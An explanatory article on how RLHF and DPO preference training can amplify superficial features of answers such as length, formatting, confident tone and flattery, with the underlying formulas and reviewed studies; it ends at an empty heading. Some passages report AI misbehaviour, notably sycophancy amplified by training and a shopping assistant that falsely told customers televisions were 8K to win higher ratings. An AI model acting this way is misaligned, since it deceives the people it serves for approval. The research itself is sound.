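# How preference training can amplify superficial attributes of answers in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

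## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Preference training is a stage in building chatbots and other AI assistants. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, has someone pick the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the language model so that answers like the chosen ones become more probable. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), started with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, moved on to text summaries, and became famous when OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of data with a simpler procedure. In both methods, an answer may be chosen because it is right, or because it is longer, tidier or more agreeable. Researchers disagree about whether training turns a slight preference for such features in the data into a strong tendency in the model,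 and much of the dispute concerns a few short formulas.

Preference training follows two earlier stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of web text. After this it can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. Developers then train it on questions paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. The resulting model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over all the answers it could write to a given prompt. The policy before preference training is called the *reference policy*.

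For example, a model might write two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Answer A uses an analogy and runs to two paragraphs, while answer B takes three plain sentences. Both are correct. A judge reads them and chooses A. The developer stores a basic record, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the judge's choice, but not the reason for it. Thousands of such records make up the *preference data*.

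### Who judges, and why by comparison

In the best-documented early case, the judges were paid contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and the contractors chose independently, each would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time.

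Users also judge answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes ChatGPT showing two candidate answers side by side, and chat products that put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Whether the company uses these clicks for training or only to compare models depends on the product.

The third kind of judge is another language model, used mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. A model consistently makes the same choice for the same reason, even when the reason is poor. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the judging model also receives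 a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better.

Developers use comparisons where no program can check the answer. A program can check a sum or run tests on a piece of code, but there is no such check for an explanation written for a child. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Tasks like these are a large part of what people want from a chatbot. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Picking the better of two answers is also far easier than writing a good one. However, the winning answer is only better than the other one in its pair, and both can be wrong.

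### From clicks to scores

To train on a click, the developer has to turn it into a number. The usual way is an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and takes the probability that a judge chooses A over B to be

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

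The log-odds of choosing answer A equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If judges would pick A 55% of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of 1.22, about 0.20. An even split corresponds to a difference of zero, a 75% preference to 1.10 and a 90% preference to 2.20.

The assumption that each answer has one score is convenient but not quite true. It implies that judges who favour A over B and B over C must also favour A over C, and Lambert notes that real preferences can break this rule. The model also gives A and B the same score difference, 0.20, whether every judge leans slightly towards A or 55 judges in a hundred always want A and the other 45 always want B.

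Nobody can collect scores for every answer a model might write, so the developer trains a second network to predict them. This is the *reward model*. It usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, with the layer that outputs words replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each record, with $y_w$ as the chosen answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, training lowers the loss

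$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the click that the judge actually made.

In the sky example, the reward model might at first give A and B equal scores, which makes the loss log 2, or 0.69. A click on A shifts the gap between the scores in A's favour, and a click on B shifts it back. Each shift is weighted by the probability that the reward model currently gives to the other answer. When the gap reaches 0.20, a click on A has a weight of 0.45 and a click on B has a weight of 0.55. Since 55% of clicks are on A and 45% are on B, the shifts cancel and the gap stays at 0.20. With enough data, minimising the loss recovers the actual size of the judges' preference.

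In practice, a pair of answers seldom gets a hundred clicks. The reward model can learn from fewer because it is one network for all prompts, so a click on answer A also shifts the scores of similar answers on other subjects. This makes it useful, and it means that a new answer's score depends on whatever features it shares with past winners. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted only 72.4% of the choices of the contractors they had learned from, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors outside that group.

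Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt's answers only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the sky question leaves the differences between scores, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. The scale of the scores does affect predictions, since doubling every score would raise the 55% preference to 60%.

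### From scores to a changed model

The crudest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*, which leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws N answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the arbitrary constant doesn't affect the choice. The drawback is that every question needs N answers. Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-N as a baseline in a dialogue experiment and found that its gains levelled off at around 128 answers per prompt. A closely related method, rejection sampling, also trains the language model on the selected answers, treating them like the example answers in instruction tuning.

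RLHF proper changes the policy itself. The aim is high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The *KL coefficient* β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, where training starts, so a smaller β allows stronger optimisation. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers of a certain kind, and its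 scores become unreliable on very different answers. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof is a rearrangement. Put both terms of the objective under one average, write the reward as β times the logarithm of exp(reward/β), and the objective becomes

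$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Under the formula, training multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 1. The score difference of 0.20 then multiplies the ratio by 1.22, so the trained policy writes A 55 times for every 45 times it writes B. Under these two assumptions, it reproduces the judges' split. Adding a constant such as 5 to every score again has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

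Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer, so they use reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the words of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse ones less so. This process approaches the exact solution but is not guaranteed to reach it. No human judges the answers during this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the earlier choices of 40 contractors shaped answers that none of them had read. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time.

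### The derivation of direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is best for it. The expression includes $Z(x)$, which nobody can calculate, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as any constant added to both scores would. The probability of the judge's choice can then be written in terms of two policies and β.

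The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Without the term that cancels, the score of an answer is then

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which goes by the name of *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for answers that training has made less probable. DPO applies the same loss as for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score:

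$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the preference data. No separate reward model appears, and the training run needs no fresh answers from the policy.

In the sky example, the model in training is identical to the reference policy before the first step, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69, as it was for the untrained reward model. The click on A then raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. The update shrinks as the implicit reward of A rises relative to that of B, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Keep β at 1, and suppose that over many clicks A becomes 10% more probable than under the reference policy and B 10% less. The implicit rewards are then about +0.10 and −0.11. Their difference before rounding is 0.20, which gives a 55% preference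 for A under the Bradley–Terry model. In theory, then, DPO and RLHF reach the same result, but in practice they differ, and real training runs rarely use a β as large as 1.

### Preference training in 2026

Since late 2024, developers have put increasing effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alongside preference training. In this method, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known result or runs code against tests. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, preference training and training on checkable tasks. Lambert writes that preference training mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in ability. He considers style more than decoration because it affects how well people take in what they read.

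The balance between the stages of training has shifted quickly. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. About two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built around a long run on reasoning problems. DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences only in the last stage, mixed with further checkable tasks. Several developers of reasoning models have also removed the KL penalty from their training on checkable tasks, arguing that this kind of reward is harder to exploit than a learned score.

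In many of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, the developer also trains a specialist model for each domain, then trains a final model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on answers that the final model writes. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 uses nine. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this merging step. Laboratories are far from unanimous about the technique. Where it is used, a habit that one specialist learned from preference data could presumably pass into the final model, even though the final model was not trained on the comparisons itself.

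Some training that looks like checking also relies on judgment. For prompts without a verifiable answer, some developers now have a language model write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a model grade answers against it. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could count. It also rewards clear organisation and engaging language, which a person or model still has to judge.

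Language models now supply the comparisons in most of the popular public datasets for DPO. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on comparisons that needed hardly any judging, because the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of the size. The leading companies still buy human comparisons, which can cost millions of dollars, and treat them as a competitive advantage. They have not made public how they balance human and machine judges in their latest models.

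## What counts as a superficial attribute and as amplification

The judges who chose answer A in the sky example may have thought the analogy would help a ten-year-old, taken two paragraphs as a sign of effort, or just liked analogies. Their recorded clicks look the same in every case, so we need a way to tell these reasons apart before we can say whether training on such clicks does harm.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a test. List some features of an answer, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as its length, its number of bullet points and whether it contains an analogy. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward, meaning how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is. Feature $\phi_i$ is *spurious* if

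$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \text{all features except } \phi_i\big].$$

A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, among answers to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature, average quality is the same whatever the value of $\phi_i$. Otherwise it is *structurally relevant*. A *superficial attribute* is a spurious feature that still affects which answer judges choose.

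A feature can indicate quality without causing it. Suppose an explanation for a child is worth 2 points with an analogy and 0 without, and nothing else matters. Among the answers collected, 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones contain an analogy. Long answers then average 1.6 points and short ones 0.4, so a judge in a hurry would do quite well by picking the longer answer. But long and short answers with an analogy are both worth 2, so length is superficial. It stops being a reliable sign of quality when a model learns to write long answers without analogies.

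The result depends on which features are on the list. If we remove "contains an analogy", length becomes relevant, because no other listed feature accounts for the 1.2-point difference. The features must also be able to vary separately, and Lamparth and colleagues admit that this requirement is fragile. For example, a three-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks. A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes $R$, and preference data alone cannot separate spurious features from relevant ones. In practice, developers who set out to remove an attribute have already decided that it is superficial.

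### Noise and taste

Random error pulls every preference towards an even split without favouring any attribute. Suppose judges prefer one answer 75% of the time but click at random in a tenth of comparisons. The observed rate falls to 72.5%, and the log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0.97. A lean towards long answers, however, points the same way in every batch of data, so collecting more data measures it more precisely but doesn't remove it.

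Disagreement between judges can be systematic rather than random. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the differences were consistently in one direction, and the researchers traced these through interviews to incompatible clinical frameworks.

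Attributes that are a matter of taste are harder to classify. If a reader follows lists more easily than prose, a list is a better answer for that reader. However, $R$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it averages over readers whenever the prompt does not identify them. Suppose 60 readers in 100 benefit from lists and the other 40 lose just as much. Lists are then relevant on average, but a model that always writes them gives 40 people worse answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a widely recognised problem, since current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. Preference training does harm these readers, but it does so by treating everyone alike, and the attribute itself has value.

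### Four hard cases

**Length.** Longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, model an answer's quality as the sum of *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in several styles and then judge each version against its ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no preference.

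Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones, although their information mass was similar. Answers written with the instruction simply to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which beat brief ones. GPT-4 was evidently not judging by length alone. These results suggest that longer answers win mostly because they contain more information. If information is counted as a separate feature, length itself is superficial.

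Caution is needed because the judge was the same model that had written the answers, and because unpredictable text is not always useful. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion, while people preferred the more concise answer. Padding therefore includes information the reader has no use for, as well as repetition.

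School mathematics avoids some of this difficulty, because the same correct solution can be short or long. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used correct solutions averaging 171 words and wordier versions averaging 477. They require a reward model to ignore length only when correctness is fixed, so a wordy correct solution should beat a wrong one as often as a concise correct one does. Penalising length can violate this standard just as rewarding it can, and some newer reward models do penalise length.

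A numbered list suits a request for a packing list but would be strange in a letter of condolence. The definition fixes the prompt, so the same format can be relevant for one request and superficial, or harmful, for another. Training goes wrong when the bonus for lists carries over from packing lists to condolence letters.

Fein and colleagues say a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a correct answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", a wrong answer with a hedge, and a direct wrong answer. Confidence therefore still affects quality when correctness is held fixed, improving right answers and making wrong ones worse. But a judge who cannot check the answer rewards confidence equally in both cases. If a confident tone adds one point of quality to a right answer and takes one from a wrong answer, constant confidence gains 0.6 points on average for a model that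 is right 80% of the time, and nothing for a model that is right half the time. The strict definition misses this case because confidence has some value, and the error is in rewarding it regardless of correctness.

When a user has failed an exam and writes that this proves they are stupid, warmth is part of a good answer, so it is not a superficial attribute. But it is easy to confuse with sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, regardless of tone. By that measure, a warm reply telling this user they are not stupid is not sycophantic. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include emotional validation and undeserved praise. A developer who trained against sycophancy in this broader sense could easily remove the warmth along with the flattery.

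### Changing one attribute at a time

One way to check whether a reward model favours an attribute is to compute the *reward gap*, the mean reward of answers with the attribute minus the mean reward of answers without it. This gap also includes the effects of whatever accompanies the attribute, like the analogies in the long answers above. A better method is *counterfactual rewriting*, which compares two versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute. In practice, a language model does the rewriting, with an instruction to change only that attribute.

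Rewriters change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", but it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points.

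Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected version back into one that started with "It", still without typos, and this second rewrite also received a reward of −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct. Across the whole experiment, as they added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain reward gap moved further from it.

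The method assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. Fixing typos in both directions satisfies the first assumption. Changing length probably does not, since a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and remove something to shorten it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test reward models on length and four other attributes. In its example of a length rewrite, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise is expanded to mention jogging, cycling, at least 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. A judge who picks the longer version may prefer it for its length or for the added information, such as the 30 minutes.

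For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than with the plain gap. They suggest that "length bias" in rewards may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison. This correction is important, but the plain gap still matters for training. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, an attribute becomes more common if the reference policy's answers with it score higher on average than those without it, whatever the reason. Training with a reward model that scores answers only on their analogies will still lengthen them if the policy tends to use analogies in its long answers. The extra length is then a side effect of better answers and little cause for concern.

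### The objection that people choose what they want

A defender of preference training could reject the idea of a superficial attribute. If people keep choosing longer and tidier answers, those are the answers they want, and a researcher who calls the difference superficial is putting their own taste above the users'. Lambert comes close to this view. He argues that style and information are intertwined, since a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, and that if training makes models more fun, "that is delivered value." He compares Tülu 3's answers to the same question before and after DPO. The information is similar, but the later answer is longer and has numbered points and headings, and Lambert thinks that average users often prefer such answers.

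The objection has roots in economics, where the theory of *revealed preference* infers what people want from what they choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* traces RLHF and DPO to this theory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) acknowledges that the approach has practical advantages because machines can observe choices, but finds no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does.

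People's choices reflect both what they want and the mistakes they make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences bundle values with other signals indiscriminately. The usual models of choice, including Bradley–Terry, allow only for random mistakes, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people also make systematic ones, for example when the framing of a choice sways them. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out that a person is consistently acting against their own preferences. A 55% lean towards long answers could therefore come from judges who value length or from judges who mistake length for effort. Lambert's explanation, that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, is compatible with both.

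Judges also usually answer a question that someone else has set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study judged how well an answer followed instructions. This is a judgment of "goodness-of-a-kind", which a judge can get wrong by their own standards.

One reply to the objection is to ask again later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings given by simulated customers right after the conversation. They scored the outcome separately: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement, and, for a suitable product, the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. During training, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the customer needed an 8K television and the assistant claimed that two of the three on offer were 8K, when none were. When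 customers instead learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, training raised both satisfaction and the score. A language model played the customers during training, so the experiment shows that immediate and later ratings can diverge, but is weaker evidence of how often real shoppers' ratings do. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who did better with the assistant trained on later ratings.

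People's later judgments are not always a reliable test, because preferences sometimes change through habit or adaptation to an addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in these cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. They would rather hold an AI assistant to standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

Whether an answer to a factual question is correct does not depend on which answer people choose. The television either has 8K resolution or it does not. The objection is therefore weak when the reader wanted a true answer and took length or confidence as a sign of one. It is strongest for tone, enjoyment and ease of reading, where an informed reader who still likes the tidier answer has made no mistake.

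### Three meanings of amplification

Researchers use "amplification" for three different comparisons, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

In one sense, amplification means that a reward model rewards an attribute more strongly than people prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly five attributes correlated with which of two rewritten answers was preferred. The correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model's scores and −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in the data, but the opposite signs mean that the reward model rewarded what these people mildly disliked. These people were also not the ones who judged the training data. A perfectly fitted reward model would only reproduce its judges' preferences, so this kind of amplification requires errors in the reward model.

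Shapira and colleagues define amplification by comparing **the trained policy with the reference policy**. They measure how often each model endorses a false belief conveyed in the prompt, and say that training amplifies sycophancy if the rate goes up. This comparison is easy to make, but it does not show whether the learned reward, the optimisation or both caused the increase.

When the trained policy is compared with the preference data, amplification means that the model's habit grows by more than the judges' preference would explain. In the sky example, with the KL coefficient β at 1, training raised answer A's share from 50% to 55%, which only matched the judges' preference. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained policy would write A 88% of the time.

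Raw percentages can mislead in this last comparison because they also depend on the starting point. If the reference policy writes A only 20% of the time, training with β at 1 raises this to 23%, well below 55%, even though the policy has shifted by the judges' full lean. A fair comparison uses log-odds. The judges' lean is 0.20 and the policy's log-odds rise by 0.20/β, so in this idealised case the lean grows whenever β is below 1.

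### The argument in four premises

The case that preference training turns a slight lean into a harmful habit has four premises:

1. **Judges favour the attribute.** Between answers that are otherwise equally good, they choose the one with the attribute more than half the time.
2. **The reward absorbs the lean.** The reward model, or the implicit reward in DPO, gives answers with the attribute higher scores on average.
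3. **Optimisation multiplies it.** The trained policy shows the attribute more often than the reference policy did, and the increase in log-odds is larger than the judges' lean.
4. **Correctness suffers.** The trained policy gives more wrong answers, or fewer right ones, because it pursues the attribute.

Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. A reward model may not learn a preference that its judges had, and a large β can limit the effect of a biased reward. The fourth premise needs the most additional evidence, since a model can become wordier at every stage of training and still get the same number of questions right. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, so the third premise depends on the second. The second does not require the first, because a reward model can acquire a preference that none of its judges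 had.

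## What judges prefer and what reward models learn from them

It is easier to notice a confident tone than to check a fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether paid judges relied on tone instead of checking facts. The study is early but still useful because it measured overall ratings and errors separately.

### Confident answers and missed errors

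One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Using separate groups matters because people who have just marked an error will probably rate the answer lower. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models.

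Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no estimated effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so we can conclude little about them.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters did not mind them or did not notice them. Some evidence suggests they did not notice. The error checkers agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Their general impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, although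 they were told to judge truth regardless of the request. Unreliable marks also make factual errors look less important in the estimate than they are.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real errors, they checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, by more in assertive answers and by less in uncertain ones. They also found more factual errors in uncertain answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the uncertain answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

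A third group rated how assertive each answer sounded. These ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and ratings of complexity did so at 0.53. The direction of causation is unclear, since a good answer may also sound more assertive to people. The comparison of error marks is better evidence because it includes a separate count of the errors, although the researchers made that count themselves, knowing what they were testing.

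They also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that RLHF was the cause.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompt and asks for a vote. The site ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives one score to each language model instead of one to each answer. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the site, added four features of the answers to this calculation: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature has its own coefficient, which separates the feature's effect on the votes from the strength of the language model.

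The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500. The coefficient for length was 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong opponent wins about 56% of votes. That is close to the 55% lean in the sky example.

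Formatting mattered much less than length, with a coefficient of 0.031 for lists and smaller ones for headers and bold text. But when LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be long.

The adjustment substantially changed the ranks of some language models. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Many of these models had nearly equal scores, so a small correction could reorder them. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

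In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the calculation to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 63.7% of votes. After adjusting for length, formatting and the strength of the language models, the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length, and the coefficient for emojis was close to zero. Much of the raw advantage of a very positive tone therefore seems to come from these other factors. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 64.8% of the time, possibly because a blunt answer is sometimes correct. In the example given, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the "very negative" answer calls the question nonsense.

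Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar site, where users compare answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. This would be an unusually clear case of a superficial influence, since waiting cannot improve a text, but slower answers may also be better in ways that the calculation leaves out.

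Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation and so has an interest in criticising free voting, gives an example of a vote for a wrong answer. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer correctly explained the difference. This single example does not show how often such votes happen.

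These calculations included length, formatting and tone because researchers already suspected that they influence choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead searched preference data for features that predict the choices, using a network that breaks text into readable components. In seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the predictive signal. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten in six datasets and gave the example of multi-paragraph answers with headers. A feature that predicts choices may also make answers better.

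The same problem limits the leaderboard studies. LMSYS points out that working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Adjusting for length therefore also removes some credit for quality. The votes show that longer answers win more often, but the first premise is about answers that are otherwise equally good, so testing it requires pairs that differ in little besides length.

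### The same pairs, judged by people and by reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions for each of five attributes: length, structure (lists and similar formatting), jargon, vagueness and what they call sycophancy. Their sycophantic rewrites mostly added agreeable phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", so flattery is a better word here. Vagueness is not really superficial, since a vague answer is usually worse.

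Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about research on language processing. Four reward models then scored both versions of each answer.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models therefore did not favour jargon, but they had not learned how much people dislike it. But they scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

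Over all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, where random choices would give 50%. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. For flattery it was 40.6%. People and reward models chose the flattering version at similar rates, but often in different pairs.

However, this disagreement rate is a poor measure of amplification. Suppose each judge prefers the longer version of every pair 55% of the time. The majority of a panel of three then chooses it 57.5% of the time. A perfectly fitted reward model scores the longer version 0.20 higher in every pair, which matches the judges' 55% preference exactly. Yet because it always ranks the longer version first, it disagrees with the panel in 42.5% of pairs. The disagreement rate reflects only which version scores higher, while the size of the difference determines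 how strongly training pushes the policy.

The calculation does not explain the reward models' errors on length and jargon. People clearly preferred the shorter or plainer version, so a reward model that had learned their preferences would nearly always have scored that version higher.

The human choices are noisy too. Judging from the agreement figures, the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time, although these judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. With about 90 usable pairs for each attribute, a rate such as 33.7% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The questions were single English prompts, and the synthetic rewrites may not resemble the padding or jargon that models produce on their own.

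### People and AI judges

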